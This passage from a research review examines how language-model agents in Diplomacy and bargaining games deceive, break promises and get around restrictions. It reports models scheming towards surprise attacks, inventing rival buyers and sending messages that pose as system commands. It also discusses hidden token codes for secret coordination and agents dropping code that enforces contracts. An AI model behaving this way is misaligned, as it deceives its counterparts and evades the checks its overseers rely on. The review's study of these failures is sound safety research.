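| Share information | What other players have done or said | 0.18 |
| Reasoning | Speculation, and reasons for moves | 0.18 |
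| Apologies | Regret about past moves | 0.18 |
| Compliment | Praise for the other player | 0.15 |
| Reassurance | Support for a player who is worried about their position | 0.15 |
| Personal thoughts | Feelings and opinions | 0.13 |

All eight correlations are positive, probably in part because people who write more use more of every tactic. When Li and colleagues adjusted for message length, rapport and talk about moves still correlated with gaining centres, but reassurance, sharing information and personal thoughts correlated with slightly worse results.

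None of these links is strong. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in gains. Programs that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres were right 61% of the time, against 50% for the simplest guess. It is also unclear whether the tactics lead to success or result from it. Eventual winners used more tactics than losers who had the same number of centres at the time, but a player whose plans are going well may also have more allies to write to.

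A fixed vocabulary such as DAIDE can express the first tactic in the table but has few tokens for the second, rapport. If rapport helps people win, a player that can only discuss moves would lose a useful tactic. But rapport could be a by-product of alliances that would have succeeded anyway.

Li and colleagues then had three models reply to messages from 1,000 negotiating phases in the human games. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Magistral, which has 24 billion parameters. Magistral's mix of tactics was closest to people's, while that of the Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 differed most, particularly in how it discussed moves and shared information.

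All three models offered less reassurance, shared fewer personal thoughts and sounded more certain than people did. People hedged, teased each other and returned to old agreements, with lines such as "lol, as I said in the beginning, I expected nothing from you". The models tended to write phrases like "Let us continue to work together."

Further training on 18,420 messages from phases in which people gained centres made the models' tactics more like people's, especially their compliments, apologies and attempts at rapport. But none of the models played a full game, so Li and colleagues don't know whether this would help them win. More human tactics might not always help, because the models still fell short on reassurance and personal thoughts, which went with slightly worse results among people once message length was taken into account.

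### The same model with and without messages

Researchers can test what messages do by running the same model in both versions of the game. Duffy and colleagues did this with o3 and Kimi-K2 because other players regarded the two models differently. Other powers stayed friendly towards o3 even when it had a large army, and the researchers wondered whether these friendships made o3 reluctant to attack.

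In silent games, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. The smaller lead is weak evidence that talking held o3 back. The reported p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 points for the first lead and 2.4 for the second. The leads differ by 2.45 points, with a standard error of about 2.8, so the difference could also be chance. Duffy and colleagues also report only the gap between the models, which might have narrowed because Kimi-K2 gained from talking rather than because o3 lost.

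Mukobi and colleagues designed a variant called Welfare Diplomacy, which gives a clearer result, but under different rules. Each Winter, a player earns one point for every supply centre it holds beyond its number of units, and it tries to collect as many points as possible in a fixed number of years. With five centres and three units, France would earn two points. All seven players can do well at once by disbanding their units and not attacking each other.

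This gives messages a different use. If England disbands the unit in Belgium, it earns an extra point every year as long as France and Germany stay out. Disbanding without some assurance from them would be rash, but France and Germany can honestly give it because they also want to disband.

Mukobi and colleagues measured joint welfare as

(u₁ × u₂ × ... × u₇)^(1/7),

where each u is one player's average points per year. Unlike an ordinary average, this formula heavily penalises inequality. If six players earn three points a year and the seventh earns nothing, the average is 2.6 but the joint welfare is zero.

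When one model played all seven powers, joint welfare was much lower without messages and tended to rise with the number of message rounds per turn. The number of rounds had little effect on basic proficiency, which is the average of the share of replies in the right format, the share of orders that were legal, and the share of supply centres the players had occupied. Proficiency was slightly higher with fewer messages, perhaps because the model had less text to confuse it. So without messages the model could still play the game, but the powers could no longer agree on peace.

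These results are hard to apply to current systems. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and many of them achieved no more joint welfare than players giving random orders. Each condition had only five games. The better models were also extremely trusting, so almost any friendly message might have reassured them. A current model might cooperate without messages, or it might use them to exploit its partners.

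Mukobi and colleagues showed how easily an agent could exploit GPT-4 players. Their agent behaved like GPT-4 until the other players had disbanded most of their units or three years had passed. It then switched to one of the silent agents that Anthony and colleagues had trained for ordinary Diplomacy, and captured its neighbours' centres. In one game, it played Germany and took a home centre from England, which had no units left. GPT-4's private reasoning still contained praise for Germany for "upholding non-aggression pacts".

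The scoring also affected how GPT-4 used its messages. Mukobi and colleagues read the output from five games of Welfare Diplomacy and found no plans to attack anybody and no alliances against a third player. Under the ordinary rules, the same model schemed. As England, it decided to "play along with Germany for now" while preparing a surprise attack. It could send the same kinds of messages in both games, but only in the ordinary game did it need to take centres from others to win. (The prompts differed too, since each explained its own rules.)

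Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) got a similar result on the value of messages with a newer model, Google's open Gemma 4 31B. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, they had it play all seven powers in four-year games of Welfare Diplomacy, with five message rounds per phase. They compared normal conversation with silence and with messages that contained only a greeting and a random number.

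Joint welfare was highest with normal conversation. The control with random messages shows that simply receiving messages isn't enough and their content matters. But there were only five games per condition, and every player was a copy of the same model. The players also didn't tell each other their exact orders. General promises such as keeping a border "frozen" can be enough for peace, but France and Germany would need more detail to attack Belgium together.

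Mohammed and colleagues mainly studied translation, but their experiments also show what happens when a channel garbles some of the messages. Germany, France and Austria used one language, the other four powers used English, and a model translated messages between the two groups. Joint welfare stayed fairly stable, but the numbers of failed orders and clashes between units varied more. In 46 messages, the translator turned "disarmament" into its opposite. Games with more of these errors tended to have more clashes and failed orders, although this is only a correlation.

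Messages seem less informative in ordinary Diplomacy. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested whether reading a player's messages helps a model predict what the other players will do. A small model trained on games with messages predicted exactly correctly 18.3% of the time without messages and 18.2% with them. A related model, scored on the other players' orders, improved only from 47.0% to 47.9%.

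OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol did better when it had the messages, even when the researchers blanked out the text. It may have used the pattern of who wrote to whom, much as Meta's imitation agents treated frequent messages as a sign of friendship. The gains must be small partly because each player sees only its own conversations. If France and Germany agree on an attack, their messages could help France predict Germany's orders, but would be little help in predicting Turkey's.

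## What each restriction prevents and what it leaves possible

Some effects of a restriction follow from the rules. A player who can't send messages can't send a false one, however capable that player is. Other effects, such as how often players with free text break their promises, can only be found by experiment. In the table below, C marks entries that are true by construction, M those that researchers measured, and I those inferred from other evidence.

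| Version | False promises | False statements of fact | Persuasion on matters outside the game | Joint plans | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | None in words (C) | None in words (C) | None in words (C) | 1.1 effective supports for other powers per 100 supports, among people (M) | Diplodocus scored 27% against people (M) |
| Fixed vocabulary, DAIDE level 30 | Possible (C) | Possible with the token FCT (C) | No tokens for it (C) | Exact orders (C) | Probably helps only bots that can judge offers (I) |
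| Contracts that software enforces | None about orders the contract covers (C) | None (C) | None (C) | Exact orders for two powers, one turn ahead (C) | Up to 2.49 times the win rate of silent agents (M) |
| The same contracts without enforcement | Possible (C); an agent tuned against sanctions broke 0.2–0.3% of contracts (M) | None (C) | None (C) | Exact orders, if both sides comply (C) | Conditional Deviators won two or three times as often as agents that kept every contract (M) |
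| Free text, Cicero | Detected in 0.8% of messages to people, with many false alarms (M) | Possible (C) | Possible, though filters block some of it (C) | 2.6 matching supports per game, against 3.5 for people (M) | 25.8% against people (M) |
| Free text, general language models | 35–51% of promises not kept, including botched orders (M) | Possible (C) | Possible (C) | 60–78% of promises to join an attack not kept (M) | Unknown against people; current models are probably much stronger than those in the tests (I) |

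The entries for silence apply to servers that also block impossible orders and administrative messages. The entry on false promises under enforced contracts applies only after both sides have accepted the contract.

Most entries about lying and outside persuasion in the first four rows follow from the rules, so they would hold for any agent. Most entries about strength describe particular agents, so a better agent would change them.

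### Why the figures don't make a ranking

Diplodocus scored 27% without conversation and Cicero 25.8% with it, but these scores don't show that talking is useless, because the two agents played different people under different conditions. Only Diplodocus's opponents knew that a program was in the game. DeepMind's ratio of 2.49 comes from games in which every player used the same networks, and the general language models mostly played copies of one fairly weak model.

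The figures for broken promises are even harder to compare. If an agent sends 200 messages in a game, makes a promise in 20 of them and breaks four, its rate of broken promises is 2% per message or 20% per promise. The methods of detection differ too. DeepMind's software compares a contract with the orders and makes no mistakes. By contrast, about half of the broken commitments that Wongkamjan and colleagues detected were false alarms, and the language model that Duffy and colleagues used as a judge couldn't distinguish a betrayal from a badly written order.

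Only a few experiments change the channel while keeping the agent the same. Kramár and colleagues tested the same frozen networks with no messages, with enforced contracts and with breakable contracts. Meta, and later Wongkamjan and colleagues, altered Cicero's messages without changing its planner. Duffy and colleagues ran two language models with and without messages, and two other teams made similar comparisons in Welfare Diplomacy. These experiments measured wins, supply centres or joint welfare, but not how much the same agent's deception changes when it moves from silence to tokens to free text.

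The closest evidence on how vocabulary size affects reliability comes from DeepMind's Learned Deviator, which broke 0.2% of its contracts when it could only propose peace and 0.3% when it could propose complete sets of orders. The agent was almost as reliable with the much larger vocabulary, but the threat of sanctions probably kept the rate low in both cases.

### Bargaining with offers alone

Studies of bargaining over prices come closer to the missing experiment. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house, with 100 negotiations per model between two copies of itself. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, and neither knew the other's limit. In one version they wrote freely, and in the other they exchanged only numbers. An earlier experiment with the same house supplied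 the human results. These are the median prices:

| Negotiators | Free text | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |

Restricting players to numbers hardly changed the price, but it prevented them from inventing an alternative to the deal, such as another interested buyer. In free text, o4-mini did this 7% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5%, and people 3%. The similar prices suggest that these lies had little effect, at least on the typical deal.

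Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran a much larger test with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer bargain over how many goods to trade and for how much money, and only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds. Liang and Xu ran 2,160 negotiations in which the models could send messages with their offers, then repeated them with numeric offers only:

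| | With messages | Offers only |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| Average rounds | 2.98 | 3.15 |
| Share of the possible joint profit, all models | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| The same, strongest models | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| The same, weakest models | 91.0% | 87.7% |

Failed negotiations became about three times as common but remained rare. The strongest models lost almost nothing, so language seems to have mattered most to the models that were worst at bargaining. This is encouraging for restricting capable agents to structured offers, at least when the deal consists of two numbers.

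Removing messages didn't make the bargaining neutral. When two copies of the same model negotiated with messages, buyers took 70% of the profit on average with Alibaba's models and 40% with OpenAI's. Without messages, buyers still took a larger share with Alibaba's models than with OpenAI's. The share taken by GPT-5-mini's buyers rose from 42% to 51%, while two of Google's models shifted towards the seller. A company that switched off messages could therefore end up with a smaller share of the profit without noticing.

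Bargainers can also conceal information when they make numerical offers. In theories of this kind of bargaining, "pooling" is when buyers with high and low demand make the same offers so that the seller can't tell them apart. A buyer can do this without saying anything false, much as a Diplomacy player who sends no messages can mislead others through support orders.

Players can reach similar scores by bargaining in very different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of three trade coloured chips that each player valued differently. The players could only propose a trade, accept or refuse. In games with three colours, people achieved 59% of the highest possible joint gain and language models up to 62%. But the models made cautious, generous proposals that other models usually accepted, while people made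 proposals that looked fairer and were refused more often. A program written for the game did best, with up to 80%, by repeatedly proposing selfish trades despite frequent refusals.

In some games, messages reduce cooperation, whether they consist of words or numbers. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) studied games played once by pairs of language models with assigned personalities. One was the stag hunt, in which both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. The paper reports that conversation reduced cooperation between agents with different personalities to 27% in this game, and that even random sequences of numbers could reduce cooperation between two cooperative agents.

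Some designers keep the structured offers but also let agents send messages in natural language. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) does this so that software can still measure the bargaining while the agents exchange the richer signals that language allows. The deal is as easy to check as it is with structured offers alone, but the agents can again falsely claim to have another buyer.

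### The case for confinement

Suppose an agent playing Germany can send only peace proposals. It can't flatter France, invent a conversation with England or pose as the game's administrator, because the server won't deliver free-text messages. Even a far more capable agent couldn't manipulate anyone in words under this restriction.

Restricting agents to fixed proposals gives a stronger guarantee than training or monitoring can. A more capable agent may learn to write lies that a detector misses, but the restriction works however well the agent writes. It also prevents the most worrying kind of persuasion, which has nothing to do with the game. Duffy and colleagues found that messages posing as system commands greatly improved how other models rated the sender. An agent that negotiates with people in free text could ask them for a password or threaten them, but it can't do either through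 a peace proposal.

Two programs could still hide messages in the order of the tokens, but such a code works only if the recipient knows it. Seeing Germany's name before France's won't make a person feel flattered or threatened. Hidden codes could therefore help agents cooperate secretly, but they wouldn't help an agent manipulate an unsuspecting listener.

The guarantee is limited to words, though, and there are at least four reasons to doubt that it makes the agent safe.

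### The same goal with fewer moves

Removing an action doesn't change what the agent is trying to achieve, so it will look for the next best way to achieve it. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a robot that is meant to tidy a house but is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, so it hides things in the wrong cupboards or under tables. If the cupboards were locked, it could still hide things under the tables. In Diplomacy, Diplodocus played without messages, but an expert still thought its support orders had lured him into a trap. Players who can talk can also deceive without lying, and Wongkamjan and colleagues mention top players who do this on purpose.

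A defender of confinement can answer that the remaining moves do less damage. There is something to this. If A is the full set of actions, S the smaller set and h(a) the harm done by action a, then

max h(a) over S ≤ max h(a) over A.

Taking actions away can't make the worst available action worse, provided that everyone else behaves as before. But the agent isn't trying to cause as much harm as possible. It picks whatever is best for itself, and that choice can become more harmful. Here are some invented values for Germany:

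| German plan | Gain for Germany | Loss for France |
|---|---|---|
| Talk France into leaving Paris empty, then attack | 6 | 12 |
| Agree on an exchange of favours | 5 | 0 |
| Attack Paris without talking | 4 | 8 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

If France is gullible, Germany will choose the first plan, and taking away its messages reduces France's loss from 12 to 8. If France is too wary to fall for it, Germany will choose the exchange of favours, and taking away its messages raises France's loss from 0 to 8.

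Some evidence suggests that the second case matters. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) compared six language models in a game where each agent chooses how much to contribute to its group. Average cooperation was 59% in silence, 70% with private messages only, and 92% with public messages. Silence prevented lies, but it also prevented most of Grok's cooperation, which rose from 4.5% in silence to 95% with both kinds of message. Gemini cooperated less with private messages (31.5%) than with none (55.5%), apparently because they let agents make side deals and promises that nobody could enforce.

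Restricting the negotiation channel can prevent only harms that need words. It can stop an agent from asking for a password, because no order on the board can make that request. It can't prevent attacks on Paris, which need only orders, and it may encourage them.

### False promises from a short list

Even a short message can be persuasive. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) cites an experiment in which four language models played a stag hunt. They never cooperated when they couldn't communicate, but cooperated 96.7% of the time when each could broadcast a single word. If one sincere word can have that much effect, an agent that says "cooperate" and then defects can do a lot of damage.

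*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* measures how often language models go back on such announcements. Across six games, nine models chose a different action from the announced one in 56.6% of scenarios, even though the announcement was only a choice between two actions or a number from 0 to 5. However, the researchers wrote the announcements and assigned them to the models, which might treat promises they chose themselves differently. The models' written reasoning mostly showed no awareness of breaking a promise. This may be because the promises were not their own, but the models may also have simply picked the best move and ignored what they had announced.

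A short list of possible promises is much easier to police. A designer can keep only the tokens that refer to something the server will publish. This would allow proposals of particular orders (XDO) but exclude statements of fact (FCT). Germany could then lie only about its own future orders, and France would find out within a turn.

Checking only helps if somebody acts on the result. In DeepMind's games, most of the benefit came from sanctions. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, some language models usually stopped cooperating once they detected a betrayal, but others kept trying to cooperate despite repeated exploitation, which made defection much more profitable. Even a perfectly checkable vocabulary wouldn't protect an agent that keeps cooperating after it detects a betrayal.

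Controlling who receives a message may be as useful as limiting which promises it can contain. In the contribution game, public messages worked far better than private ones, although their content was no more restricted. But the benefit depends on the agent. Alibaba's Qwen was deceptive 33.5% of the time when it could send only public messages, compared with 20.3% when it could also send private ones.

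### Acts the contract doesn't name

Software that enforces a contract checks only the acts the contract mentions. Under DeepMind's peace contract, for example, Germany can still enter an empty Burgundy and then attack Paris once the contract expires.

A contract can close this gap by listing everything Germany may do, rather than what it may not do. In DeepMind's other protocol, each contract gives a complete set of orders for both sides, so no unit is free to do something unexpected that turn. This is an old technique in computer security, where a list of permitted actions is usually safer than a list of forbidden ones.

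Contracts are harder to use when they have to last beyond the current turn. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* distinguishes contracts that leave several courses of action open from contracts that require something that turns out to be impossible. Specifying complete orders prevents the ambiguity but makes it more likely that a contract can't be carried out. Suppose Germany signs a contract in the Spring to support France from the Ruhr in the Fall, and Russia then drives the German army out of the Ruhr. Germany can't comply, and software that allows only the agreed order would leave it with no legal order to give.

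DeepMind's contracts avoid this because they cover only the coming turn, when both sides know which units they have. Longer agreements require someone to write a clause for every contingency or decide cases as they arise. Wyse and colleagues, whose coded contracts worked well on a small board, warn that such contracts may do worse in volatile settings where nobody can foresee every outcome. The answer to this objection therefore works for a single turn but weakens with each additional turn the contract covers.

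### Players outside the deal

Only one player can win, so whatever France and Germany gain from a binding contract comes at the expense of the other five. A rule that allowed only contracts harmless to other players would therefore forbid every contract that helps both of its parties.

Giving outsiders a say in a deal has the same problem. Tewolde and colleagues had language models design contracts and choose among them by approval voting, in which each participant votes for every proposal it finds acceptable. If all seven powers had to approve the deal over Belgium, England would refuse, but if a majority were enough, four powers could vote to divide up the other three.

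But England agreed to play a game in which players make deals against each other, so it doesn't need protection from losing. The objection matters when the outsiders never agreed to compete, as with customers of two companies that fix prices. Unlike in Diplomacy, both sides of many real deals can gain without taking anything from anybody else. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes research on "safe Pareto improvements", restrictions on what agents can commit to that are guaranteed not to harm any party. A designer could require something like this for deals between buyers and sellers, as long as people outside the deal also count as parties.

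That requirement supplements enforcement, which alone does not help outsiders. An agent that is completely honest with its partner can still do more harm than a dishonest agent.

### Three places to put a restriction

A ban on moving into Burgundy can be built into the environment, the agent's own code or the agent's incentives. It fails for different reasons in each, even if the wording is the same.

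When the environment enforces a restriction, the server refuses any order that breaks it. This is the most robust arrangement because it applies to every agent, including those whose owners would like to cheat. It fails when the designer overlooks a channel. DAIDE, for example, leaves administrative messages unchecked and also lets any player in a silent game insist that a turn last until the deadline. If everyone else is ready early, they will notice the delay but can't see who caused it. Two programs with a prior agreement could still use it as a signal.

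The environment can also fail because of its operator. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that mediators may act in their own interest, as when an auctioneer exploits what the bidders reveal. If England's owner ran the server that registers contracts, England could read France and Germany's plan before writing its own orders.

A server can make simple checks that agents make badly. In Liang and Xu's experiments with messages, the weakest models accepted deals that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse such deals, while the strongest models never accepted one. Software that calculates the profit before confirming a deal would prevent these losses with any model.

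DeepMind's negotiators keep their contracts because their program masks the forbidden orders. This restriction always holds while the code is in place, but other players cannot tell whether it is. A Simple Deviator is essentially a Baseline Negotiator without that code, and it wins more often against honest partners, so an owner who cares only about winning has a reason to delete the code.

Agents could show each other their code before making a deal. *Conditional Recall* notes that the other side may not be able to inspect all of it, and that the owner can change it after the inspection. In experiments mentioned in *Policy-Conditioned Policies*, language models that could read each other's programs both cooperated and deceived. One solution is for a neutral server to hold and run the inspected code, but this moves the restriction into the environment.

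A restriction in code can also be inaccurate. Cicero's filters had to classify English sentences by meaning, and they missed about a third of the contradictions in Meta's test. Masking an order, by contrast, is exact because the program has a list of orders.

**Learned incentives.** The agent can still march into Burgundy, but it has learned from training or experience that doing so leaves it worse off. The clearest case is the Learned Deviator, which kept its contracts only while its partners could punish it. Such a restriction fails whenever the situation differs from the one in which the agent learned to behave. Failures are most likely when the stakes are high, because the agent then gains most from breaking a promise.

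Instructions have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, models that had agreed on a supply contract broke it in 16% to 90% of episodes when nothing enforced it, and making the contracts easier to satisfy didn't help. Instructions or incentives against cheating reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but this still doesn't guarantee compliance, and the agents earned significantly less. An owner who noticed the lost earnings might remove the instruction.

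Unlike the other two, incentives can cover acts that nobody thought to list, since a partner can retaliate against a march into Burgundy even if no contract mentioned it. A sensible design would probably use the server for acts that designers can define exactly, and reputation or sanctions for the rest. DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents would have to be changed to fill that role, because they retaliate only against breaches of a contract.

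### From a board game to a real contract

Companies already use software agents to negotiate. Liang and Xu report that Walmart has used agents from Pactum to arrange small purchases with thousands of suppliers. Results from Diplomacy apply only partly to such negotiations.

Agreements in Diplomacy are unusually easy to police, since France can see as soon as the turn ends whether Germany did what it promised. The game also involves no luck, and Kramár and colleagues list as a limitation that their methods assume agents know exactly what will happen after any combination of moves.

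In DeepMind's games, one forbidden order proves that a player cheated. Cheating is harder to identify under the supply contracts in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. A supplier promises food for catering, but prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing. If a delivery doesn't arrive, the customer may not know whether the supplier cheated. Suppose half of all suppliers are honest and lose 10% of their deliveries by accident. The other half have the same accidents and also skip 10% of the remaining deliveries on purpose, so they fail 19% of the time. After one failed delivery, the chance that the supplier is a cheat is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.10), or about 66%.

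Numbers can still be ambiguous outside a game. Liang and Xu found four deals in which GPT-4o-mini had entered the price of a single item where the form asked for the total payment. People or software then have to decide what the parties meant, which a numbers-only channel was supposed to make unnecessary.

The lessons from Diplomacy should apply best to deals that a platform can complete by itself, such as an exchange of digital assets, because the platform can control both the offer and the delivery, much as the Diplomacy server handles both the messages and the orders. The lessons apply least well when the important acts happen later and outside the platform. For example, a numbers-only channel prevents a supplier's agent from inventing a rival customer in that channel, but the agent can still do so by e-mail if it has access, and the supplier can still send poor goods.
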